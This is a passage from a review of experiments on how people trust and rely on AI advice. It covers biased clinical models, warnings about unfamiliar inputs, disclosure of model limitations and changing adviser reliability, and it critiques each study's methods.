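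Screen layout also affected accuracy. When the button for adopting the AI's suggestion as the leading diagnosis was at the bottom of the list of options instead of the top, accuracy with AI was 12 percentage points lower for dermatologists and seven points lower for primary care physicians. Both differences were larger than the amount by which the AI widened the accuracy gap between skin tones.

In a later experiment, Xuhai Xu and colleagues gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians help from an AI that performed evenly across skin tones. Accuracy rose, and this time the differences between skin tones shrank. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that some participants saw only a prediction and a confidence level, while others saw similar images, a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. MIT IMES's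 *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people improved mainly by deferring to the AI, and that they trusted the written explanations whether they were right or wrong. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians. Together, the two experiments suggest that an AI that performs evenly across groups can still narrow or widen the gap between them, so developers need to test it with the people who will use it.

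### Clinicians using a biased model

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the opposite case, using a model they had deliberately made wrong about certain patients. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

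The clinicians saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and some with predictions from a biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps showing which areas of the chest X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

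Clinicians working without AI were right about 73% of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant (Physician's Weekly, 2023). Some heat maps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but clinicians still followed the predictions.

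To distrust the model's predictions only for older patients, a clinician would have had to notice from a handful of cases that the pneumonia scores followed age. The heat map was a clue only to someone who saw a highlighted bone and concluded that the model was in effect estimating the patient's age. The experiment therefore shows that clinicians did not identify the affected group on their own. It did not test whether they could discount the model for patients over 80 when told to, which is a much easier task.

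*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) came closer to testing that, though with parole decisions. Participants made decisions unaided, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual display of its bias, shown as they decided. The display made their decisions fairer. That is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what the bias was and could show it, while a hospital would have to find it first.

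### What clinicians want to know about the training population

Clinicians need to know which patients a model was trained on to judge whether it suits a particular patient. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024. Most participants in both groups said that clinicians need to be able to compare their patient with the model's training population.

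The clinicians wanted to know where the data came from, how many patients there were, whom the developers had excluded and how common each type of patient was. One asked whether a model trained almost entirely on patients with stage N1 cancer would still be suitable for someone at N2. Another worried about forgetting during the working day that some patients had been excluded, such as those who were pregnant or very overweight.

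The researchers showed all 16 people three kinds of documentation, filled in for the same model:

- **Model Cards** are short summaries that developers write largely for other developers. The participants liked these least.
- **Model Facts** is a label for clinicians, based on the fact boxes that accompany some medicines. Its first page was the most popular, but it left out the size of the training population, who was excluded and how common each type of patient was.
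- **TRIPOD-AI** is a checklist for academic papers about prediction models. It included that information, but clinicians found its account of the mix of patients overwhelming and too technical.

The participants also criticised how developers fill in such documents. AI experts said the sections on limitations are often vague and easy to miss, and that developers without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations matter. Clinicians found the AUROC hard to act on. One pointed out that a model with a score of 0.88 can still be poor if it has the wrong balance of missed cases and false alarms for the question at hand.

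Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Clinicians were divided. One said that some 72-year-old patients function better than their age suggests, so the doctor should decide which patients the model fits. Others expected staff to ignore pop-up warnings, as they already ignore many alerts.

This was a small study of volunteers at specialist hospitals, and everyone saw the documents in the same order. It recorded what people said they wanted, not whether the information improved their decisions. A comparison with the training population would mainly help when the problem is sparse data. Labels for women could be biased even if women made up half of that population. To detect that bias, a clinician would need to know how the developers decided who had the disease. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, includes that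 question in its checklist, along with "Were patients like mine studied?"

Sometimes an AI tool's accuracy for a particular group of patients is unknown. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a new study of an AI skin tool in which the researchers acknowledged that they had not taken skin tone into account.

### Objections to trusting by group

The labels for groups are often crude. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, argues that broad racial categories should not stand in for pigmentation, since people of one race can have very different skin tones. The Fitzpatrick scale is better, but it measures how skin reacts to the sun, not its colour, and divides light skin more finely than dark skin. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (Shah, Sankhe and colleagues, 2025) found that how developers group the Fitzpatrick types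 affects a model's accuracy and bias.

Broad patient groups can hide differences in accuracy. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) reports that the accuracy gap between skin-tone groups for three models was 5–8 points with three groups and 10–12 points with six. Part of that increase may be due to chance, because the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them.

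Patients also belong to several groups at once. A model may be accurate for women and for people over 80 but poor for women over 80, and separate figures for sex and age would not reveal the problem. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched an imaging model's results for such combinations, one of which was men with a high body mass index. The model was right for 89% of these men but detected only about one in ten of those who had the target condition. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and three weight bands make 144 groups, and splitting patients by every combination soon leaves too few in each group to measure accuracy.

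Errors that appear related to a patient's group may also have another cause. For example, clinics that see more patients with dark skin may also see different diseases. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. They tested a model trained on images of skin cancer and similar growths. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each disease category equal weight, fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions absent from its training. In a separate test that kept the diseases similar, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14. The model did worst on the lightest skin, while another did worst on the darkest.

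Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a Google model in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. In 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco, the model's errors were associated with certain types of skin condition but not with patients' demographics.

Neither study rules out a real difference between skin tones. Kunwor and colleagues had only 55–77 test images for each skin-tone group, and the Google study included only 63 cases with skin types V or VI. But if accuracy depends mainly on the disease, a doctor who distrusts a cancer-trained model for everyone with dark skin will ignore useful advice about moles on dark skin and accept poor advice about eczema on light skin.

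Lower trust can also deny a group help that it needs more than others do. Suppose an AI is right for 80% of patients with light skin and 70% of those with dark skin, while a doctor is right for 75% and 60%. The doctor should trust the AI less for patients with dark skin, but following it gains ten percentage points for them and only five for the others. A warning that the AI is "less accurate on dark skin" would be true, but a doctor who responded by ignoring the AI would harm the patients the warning was meant to protect. A useful warning has to compare the AI with the doctor who will use it, which few developers can do.

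### Local testing

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by testing the model on its own patients. The test shows how the model performs with local diseases, cameras and staff, and nobody has to decide in advance whether skin tone or disease matters more. If the results are poor, the hospital or developer can adapt the model. The Google model's top three suggestions included the right diagnosis for 74% of photographs taken by clinicians and 71% of those taken by patients. After the researchers retrained its final layer with extra examples of rarer conditions, the figures were 86% and 84%.

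Adapting a model may take little data if its initial training was broad enough. Kunwor and colleagues found that DermLIP, a model trained on a wide range of skin conditions, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 with about ten labelled examples of each disease category, which was at least as good as training on several thousand images. The cancer-trained model stayed at about 0.2. Guessing among the seven categories would give only 0.14, but even 0.41 is too low for a clinic to depend on.

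Local tests do not solve the problem of biased labels if local doctors miss the same diagnoses. If they also miss heart failure in women, the model will appear to work. The hospital would need diagnoses from an independent source, such as heart scans of a random sample of women, including those whose doctors suspected nothing. The model's accuracy for small groups also remains hard to measure, because a single hospital sees even fewer of these patients than the developer did.

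### Judging the case instead of the group

Another approach is to consider how certain the AI is about each patient instead of which group the patient belongs to, since both rare and common groups can include textbook and unusual cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of a severe lung condition, found that doctors were more accurate than the AI on the chest X-rays it was least confident about. Having the AI read the X-rays first and pass uncertain ones to a doctor did better than either working alone.

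This works only if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. A model trained on biased labels can be confidently wrong because the omissions form a consistent pattern in the training data. The 2023 study was also a simulation that combined answers doctors and the AI had given separately. It assumed that a doctor who knows the AI has declined to answer will decide as if there were no AI.

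Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again using patients with respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI made at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions. The other group instead saw a message that the model deferred to them, but could still see its other predictions for the same patient.

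| Decisions with a potentially harmful prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the additional unnecessary treatment but did not help the patients who went without treatment they needed. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the diseases whose predictions they could still see. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

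A model that defers when uncertain will defer more often on patients who are rare in its training data, so these patients could bear more of the resulting undertreatment. The 78 clinicians who had used decision support before withheld needed treatment only two percentage points more often with AI than without it, compared with 13 points for the rest. But the previous users were also older and more often physicians, so practice with such tools may not explain the difference.

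## Experiments on unfamiliar inputs: do people notice, and do warnings help?

An AI system will usually give an answer even when the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases in its training data. Record-breaking heat is one example from weather forecasting. Unless the developer has built in a warning, the answer looks the same as any other, and the user has to notice that the case is unusual.

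*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) showed that health models can go badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. It tested three models on data like those used in training, then on similar data from another source.

| Model | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on similar data from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, from images | 92% | 74% |
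| Lung sounds, from recordings | 79% | 2% |
| Parkinson's disease, from movement | 82% | 27% |

The lung model chooses between four answers, so random guessing would have been right about 25% of the time. The models also gave confident-looking diagnoses for data unrelated to their task. The skin model, for example, classified every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. Someone using a lung-sound app might realise they had recorded a conversation by mistake, but would have no reason to suspect that their stethoscope was the problem.

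### More reliance where the model was worse

In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied how people respond to covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. Lai, Carton and colleagues describe the result as surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022): people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate.

This is the opposite of what good calibration would produce, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% on familiar cases to 65% on unfamiliar ones. A user whose own accuracy falls from 75% to 55% should follow the model on both, while a user whose accuracy stays at 75% should follow it only on the familiar cases. Users who find the unfamiliar cases difficult may rely on the model without considering whether its accuracy has fallen too.

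Lai and colleagues also cite experiments on predicting reoffending and people's professions. These suggested that people working with an AI are more likely to outperform both the AI alone and people alone on out-of-distribution cases, because the AI performs worse on them. If so, people may defer most on the cases where their own judgment would help most.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

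In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that when people never find out whether a model's advice was right, they judge the model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure.

In three experiments, online workers predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. They read 22 facts about the pair, such as their ages and how attractive one had found the other, and made a first prediction. They then saw a model's prediction and gave a final answer. The events were real, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

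In the first experiment, 301 participants judged 20 pairs that people usually feel confident about, then 10 that people usually feel unsure about. They never learned the right answers. Depending on the group, the model agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 pairs, but it was right on 70% of them in every group.

All three groups saw identical advice on the last ten pairs. When the model disagreed with their initial answer, people in the 100% group switched to its answer more often than those in the 40% group, by about half a standard deviation. People relied more on the model's advice, both right and wrong, when it had agreed with them more often earlier. This earlier agreement also made them think the model was more accurate, although it was not.

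Most people were wrong about six of the first 20 pairs. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six errors, while the one that agreed least got all six right. People relied most on the first model, although it could add less to their own judgment than any other. Someone who shared the majority's views could have scored at most 70% with it, but could have scored 100% with the second model by knowing exactly when to follow it.

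In Lu and Yin's second experiment, the 466 participants were also told, after the first 20 pairs, that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Their reliance then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect. But reliance differed by only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between the 50% and 80% groups, a fairly weak response that suggests poor resolution. Everyone again received the same advice on the last ten pairs, so participants were applying an accuracy figure from earlier pairs, on which the models differed, to pairs on which the advice was identical.

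The third experiment varied how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. The main analysis covered 308 of the 402 participants, to keep agreement levels similar across groups. Disagreement on cases where people felt sure reduced their reliance on the model only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If they had mostly agreed on cases they were unsure about, such disagreement had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin suggest that people use confident disagreements to look for obvious mistakes, and that agreement on uncertain cases may make a model seem to reason as they do.

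### Why agreement can fail when the inputs change

Agreement can be a useful cue. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability h, a model is right with probability m, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree with probability

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model on 82% of cases and with a 60% accurate one on 58%. About 30 cases would usually be enough to tell the two models apart.

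Now suppose the inputs change and the person's accuracy drops to 55%, but they feel as sure as before. They will agree with the better model on 54% of cases and with the worse one on 51%, so they would need about 2,000 cases to tell the models apart. Agreement has become almost useless as a cue to which model is better, and the person's experience gives no sign of this.

The formula also assumes that the person and the model make unrelated errors. A doctor and a model that both learned mainly from pictures of light skin may miss the same rash on dark skin, and the doctor will be reassured by their agreement. Conversely, if a new disease makes the doctor's habits outdated but a newly retrained model handles it well, the doctor will see more disagreement and wrongly trust the model less.

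Even a statistical rule for combining human and AI forecasts can fail on an unfamiliar topic. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted such a rule to some topics and tested it on one left out. For some of the left-out topics, the rule did much worse than one fitted to that topic. On one of the two datasets, changes in performance sometimes coincided with large changes in how strongly the human and AI forecasts were correlated. A user who has learned how their judgment compares with a model's on one subject therefore cannot assume that the relationship will hold on another.

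*To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that people often have to deal with data from unknown distributions, for which performance measured on a particular dataset is an unreliable guide. Displaying a published accuracy figure could even do harm. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, people relied on such a figure instead of on how often the model agreed with them. A hospital that displays "91% accurate" beside every prediction may therefore lead staff to dismiss a run of disagreements that should have made them suspicious.

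### Showing how familiar a case is

Software can compare a new input with the training data and show the user the result. Park and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with already trained models.

A neural network converts an image or recording into lists of numbers, one list at each of its layers, before it gives an answer. The software records the average of these numbers for every class of training example, such as melanoma, and how much they vary. For a new input x, it then calculates

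M(x) = max over c of [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

where f(x) is the network's numbers for the input, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes their spread. The result is the squared distance to the nearest class, with a minus sign, so a score near zero means that the input is familiar.

Dividing by the spread changes the score. Suppose there is only one class and one number, with an average of 6. If the standard deviation is 1, an input of 9 is three standard deviations away and scores −9. If the standard deviation is 3, it is only one standard deviation away and scores −1.

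Another method measures how features occur together. It records the lowest and highest values of these measurements in the training data, then adds up how far a new input falls outside those ranges. The software flags the input if its total is higher than that of 95% of familiar examples.

Park and colleagues report that the detectors identified unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most cases. The researchers turned the detection result into a "confidence score" and showed it to people using the health models. Participants relied on the models selectively, trusting results with a high score enough to make a medical decision and disregarding those with a low score. They also considered the models more trustworthy when they could see the score.

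The result shows that people respond to the score, so they will also respond when it is wrong. The name "confidence" could also mislead them, because it suggests the probability that an answer is right, while the score measures how closely the input resembles the training data.

### Familiar errors and harmless surprises

A model can fail on an input that looks familiar. For example, a score calculated only from the inputs could not detect the change in the definition of sepsis, because patients' readings looked the same as before. Such a score also can't detect biased labels. If doctors tend to miss heart failure in women, women with the condition would still look familiar to a model trained on those doctors' records.

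A model can also succeed on something new, as the European Centre's AI weather model did with the 2025 Gulf Coast snowstorm. In medicine, a photograph from a new camera may have unusual colours but show a mole that is easy to diagnose.

Even an accurate detector can raise many false warnings when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones. Suppose also that the AI is right on 90% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, that a user working alone is right on 75% of both, and that flagged and unflagged cases of each type are equally difficult. The table compares the results when one case in ten is unfamiliar and when one in a hundred is.

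| | 10% unfamiliar | 1% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about cases that really are unfamiliar | 68% | 16% |
| AI's accuracy when there is a warning | 63% | 84% |
| Overall accuracy if the user always follows the AI | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Overall accuracy if the user rejects the AI after every warning | 87.7% | 89.1% |

Following the warnings helps in the first setting but does slight harm in the second, although the detector is equally good in both. This is because the AI in the second setting is still more accurate than the user on flagged cases. A useful warning would therefore include the AI's accuracy on flagged cases, measured where the system is used.

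Users may also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning, just as clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment may have misread the AI's missing predictions. A system can instead tell users when an input is typical, so they don't have to guess what a missing warning means. *Warnings and Endorsements*, a paper in *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*, considers both kinds of message for human–AI work that involves outliers (unusual cases). However, an endorsement that an input is typical may make users more likely to accept the AI's errors on cases that look familiar.

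### Information about the model as a whole

Telling people about a model once, before they use it, is easier than attaching a reliable warning to each case, but people can't tell from general information which answers to reject. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) found that information about a model's training data, design or performance made people follow both correct and incorrect recommendations more often.

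Training people to judge their own ability can help some users and harm others, even when average results barely change. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial made no significant difference to average performance or reliance. Participants who had overestimated their performance relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial, while those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. Participants who had judged themselves accurately changed little.

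Other researchers have tried to teach people about the model's weaknesses. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, a 2022 paper by Chiang and Yin, concerns lessons in machine learning. *To Err Is AI!*, a study of 234 people, examined whether critically evaluating a model while debugging it would help them assess it. Such an exercise can make trust more specific only if people connect the errors they see with a recognisable type of input. If they conclude only that the model makes mistakes, they may reject its good advice too.

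### Disclosing a model's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (May 2026) tested whether a frank introduction improves trust. The 418 participants, all members of the UK public, each saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw the original image, a melanoma score, a heat map explaining that score, and a reliability score.

The reliability score is another measure of familiarity. At each layer of the network, software finds the training examples most like the new image and checks whether they are consistent with each other. The score can conflict with the other information on the screen. In an example of one type of case in the study, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 and the heat map overlapped 90% with an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was only 11.

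The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. One had no examples, one had two confident predictions, one had two unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth also had an example of each, and showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin lesion could greatly change the prediction.

Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. On average, those who had learned about the AI's limitations gave different ratings from those who had seen no examples. The effect on calibration appeared with some measures of the AI's performance but not others. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for pre-existing differences between participants.

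The group that learned about limitations did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the demonstration, so the experiment cannot show that disclosing the limitation, rather than giving more information in general, caused the difference. It also measured ratings, not whether people followed the advice, so it cannot show that disclosure reduced reliance at all, let alone selectively.

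Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. The researchers nevertheless conclude that people's experience mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%.

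Much of that 31% may come from how calibration is calculated. Suppose everyone trusts the AI at 70%, but it is right on 60% of one set and 80% of another. People who saw the first set will appear to trust it ten points too much, and people who saw the second ten points too little. The set will then explain all of the difference in calibration, even though nobody noticed how accurate the AI was. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings, which supports this interpretation.

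The images also came from the same collection as the training data, though they were not used in training. The study is therefore a better test of whether people heed a general warning than of whether they recognise unfamiliar cases.

### Letting people write the rules

Lai and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call conditional delegation. People decide beforehand which kinds of input the model can handle, instead of judging each piece of advice as it arrives. They tested this on social media moderation, where a model predicts whether a comment is toxic.

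Moderators already use software that reports every comment containing certain words, but this catches friendly swearing along with abuse. Under conditional delegation, the software reports a comment only if it contains a chosen word and a model predicts that it is toxic. People choose the words by searching real comments and looking at the model's predictions. They need to judge whether the predictions make sense, but they do not need the correct answers.

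In a randomised experiment, 240 online workers wrote rules either for a model trained on comments from the same community or for one trained on different data. The experiment measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. The workers' rules gave higher precision than the model alone in both cases. They also beat the ordinary word list when the model was trained on the same community's comments, but not when it was trained on different data, so a moderator would have done better without that second model.

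These rules make reliance selective by design, and they put functional specificity into practice by marking out types of input that the model does not separate. Explanations of the model's predictions also helped people find suitable words more efficiently. But a moderator has to notice that a word separates good predictions from bad ones, and many differences have no such marker. For example, no rule as simple as a keyword identifies an unfamiliar stethoscope or a change in how doctors define a disease.

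The rules also do nothing about toxic comments that contain none of the chosen words. Lai and colleagues accepted this because volunteer moderators have limited time and already ignore comments outside their word lists. A missed case can do much more harm in medicine, so a hospital would need another way to handle patients its rules left out.

Lai and colleagues had also tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. Like the Michigan nurses, the moderators were reacting to unwanted alerts, which are easier to notice than missed cases.

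## Experiments with an adviser whose reliability changes

In the experiments on unfamiliar inputs, the cases changed while the adviser stayed the same. Other researchers have changed the adviser's reliability, usually without telling participants, to see whether trust changes with it. Mostly, trust has not matched the change. It has moved too little, stayed low after the adviser recovered, or even risen after the advice got worse.

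### Three hundred decisions with a changing aid

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an earlier study by Rittenberg and colleagues, *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, in which two groups of people made 300 decisions with an automated aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust fell in both groups.

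People with more confidence in their own ability adjusted their trust more as the aid's reliability changed. This may be because people whose confidence is justified can check the aid's answers against their own. Older theories treated self-confidence mainly as something that reduces trust, because people who feel sure of themselves have less use for an aid.

Holland and colleagues ran a similar experiment to see how people used the advice. Their 80 participants, all online workers, judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49. They answered, saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer, but they never learned which answer was right. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points after every 50 pictures.

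This time, average trust did not change significantly in either group. When people disagreed with the aid, however, they switched to its answer more often in the group where it improved, by about two percentage points per block of 50 pictures, and less often in the group where it got worse, by about three. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Over the whole experiment, the switching rate shifted by 10 to 15 points in response to a 50-point change in reliability.

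Holland and colleagues conclude that people's use of an aid can change with its reliability while their trust stays the same. But the results could look the same even if nobody had noticed the change in reliability. When an aid is always right, people are wrong every time they disagree with it, and they probably feel less sure in those cases. When the aid is no better than a coin toss, a reasonably good judge has classified the picture correctly in most disagreements.

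Suppose someone is right 75% of the time when working alone. When they disagree with the aid, they switch to its answer 40% of the time if their own answer was wrong and 25% of the time if it was right. Even if these rates never change, they will switch in 40% of disagreements with the perfect aid and about 29% of disagreements with the coin-toss aid, a difference about as large as the one in the experiment. People's final answers also became more accurate as the aid improved, but that would happen even if they switched at a fixed rate.

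Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed another 80 people the right answer after every picture. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who started with an unreliable one, even though the first group's aid ended up right only half the time and the second group's ended up always right. Participants had seen the outcomes of 300 decisions, far more than a perfect Bayesian would need to detect even a smaller change.

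Inattention may explain part of this. Holland and colleagues excluded 59 of their 139 recruits for doing little better than guessing, but the 2025 paper describes no such screening. Its participants also rated their trust 30 times on the same sliding scale, which may have encouraged them to repeat earlier ratings. Still, the result suggests that outcome feedback may not be enough to make trust follow accuracy.

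In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) describe four experiments in which 131 people reported more trust in an AI, and less distrust, after its advice had been much worse for a stretch in the middle. Participants sorted abstract shapes by rules they had not learned, or judged whether pictures were real or fake. The researchers wrote the advice themselves but presented it as coming from an AI.

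Peters and Scharlau also told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. These participants did worse than those given neutral instructions. Like other general warnings, the instruction did not identify which advice to reject. The researchers see the result as a reason to question chatbots' standard disclaimers.

### A handful of confidently wrong answers

Errors are easier to notice when the AI seemed sure of its answer. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to test how people react to such errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. For each question, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned whether they were right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could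 know the answers or look them up.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when the answer was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Starting at question 11, though, the AI gave some participants a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence before going back to normal. The table shows how the length of that run affected participants' bets.

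| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets afterwards | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

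Three confidently wrong answers were enough to lower bets significantly, and more than five did not lower them further. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five such answers still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for those who had seen none. By the end, those five answers made up one in twelve of all the answers they had seen, down from a third at question 15.

In the last 20 questions, they were right about the AI 90% of the time, nearly as often as people who had seen no misleading answers, but their bets had not recovered as well. Betting cautiously cost them money. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who is right more than half the time earns most on average by betting the full ten cents. From question 19 onwards, they earned 158 cents, compared with 207 for people who had seen no misleading answers.

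Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested the opposite fault, in which the AI gave five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. This lowered bets less than confident errors did, but it reduced earnings almost as much. Participants then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with neither fault. An AI that reports low confidence in correct answers may therefore do more harm than the drop in users' trust suggests.

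The bets measure trust only indirectly. Participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet shows that they doubted their own judgment of the AI, which is not quite the same as doubting its answers. The average session lasted under seven minutes, so the experiment shows that the effect can persist over 45 questions in one sitting, but not that it lasts for days.

### Whether distrust spreads between functions

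In another version of the game, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed maths and trivia questions, labelled each one and made the AI confidently wrong about only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other, even though the AI was no less reliable on the other type than before. These figures combine runs in which the AI was wrong about maths with runs in which it was wrong about trivia, so they do not show whether distrust spreads more easily from maths to trivia or from trivia to maths.

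Participants showed some functional specificity, since they became more cautious about the faulty type, but their caution was far from limited to it. Some spread is reasonable, because an AI that overstates its confidence on maths questions may do the same on trivia. How likely this is depends on how the system works. The researchers point out that some chatbots send different tasks to different specialised models, and users cannot see this.

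A good opinion of an AI's work on one task can also carry over to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed constant within each one. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

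Biswas and colleagues think rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because experience with grammar is better than nothing when a user has no other information about the AI's travel advice. The larger problem is that after seeing results from the new task, people corrected their estimates of the AI's reliability only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. Those estimates were the main influence on whether they accepted the AI's answers.

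Richardson and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. A bad alert may therefore make hospital staff less willing to use a good one.

Drivers seem better at judging a car's features separately. In *Team at Your Service*, Wintersberger (2023) expected that giving each of a car's subsystems its own conversational assistant would improve calibration. Participants supervised a partly automated car while reading and talking to the assistants, but their trust ratings, monitoring and driving behaviour did not confirm this.

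Participants' functional specificity was already high, so the assistants had little room to improve it. Separate voices might still help in a product whose functions are harder to tell apart. Participants also based their overall trust in the car mainly on the system that did the driving, so a single question about trust in such a car would mostly measure trust in that system.

In *Feature-Specific Trust Calibration in Physical AI Systems*, Stocker, Richter and Ebinger (2025) measured trust in individual features of partly automated cars at several points in time and interviewed the users. Trust differed significantly between features and changed as people gained experience. This shows that people distinguish between features, but good calibration also requires trusting the more reliable ones more. A driver might distrust a lane-keeping system because it feels jerky, even if it seldom fails.

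Distrust seems to spread least between parts that look separate. In the process-control experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar, independent ones. Drivers also told car features apart well, and each feature has its own name and job. More than half of the distrust spread between maths and trivia questions, which were labelled but came from the same AI on the same screen. The studies measured trust in different ways, so this ranking is only rough.

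### The timing and seriousness of errors

People can also trust two systems differently when both have made the same number of errors. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people each watched an AI classify 14 images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. The AI made either no errors or one, a false alarm about a harmless image that came first, last or at a random point. A separate group had already judged which false alarms were serious.

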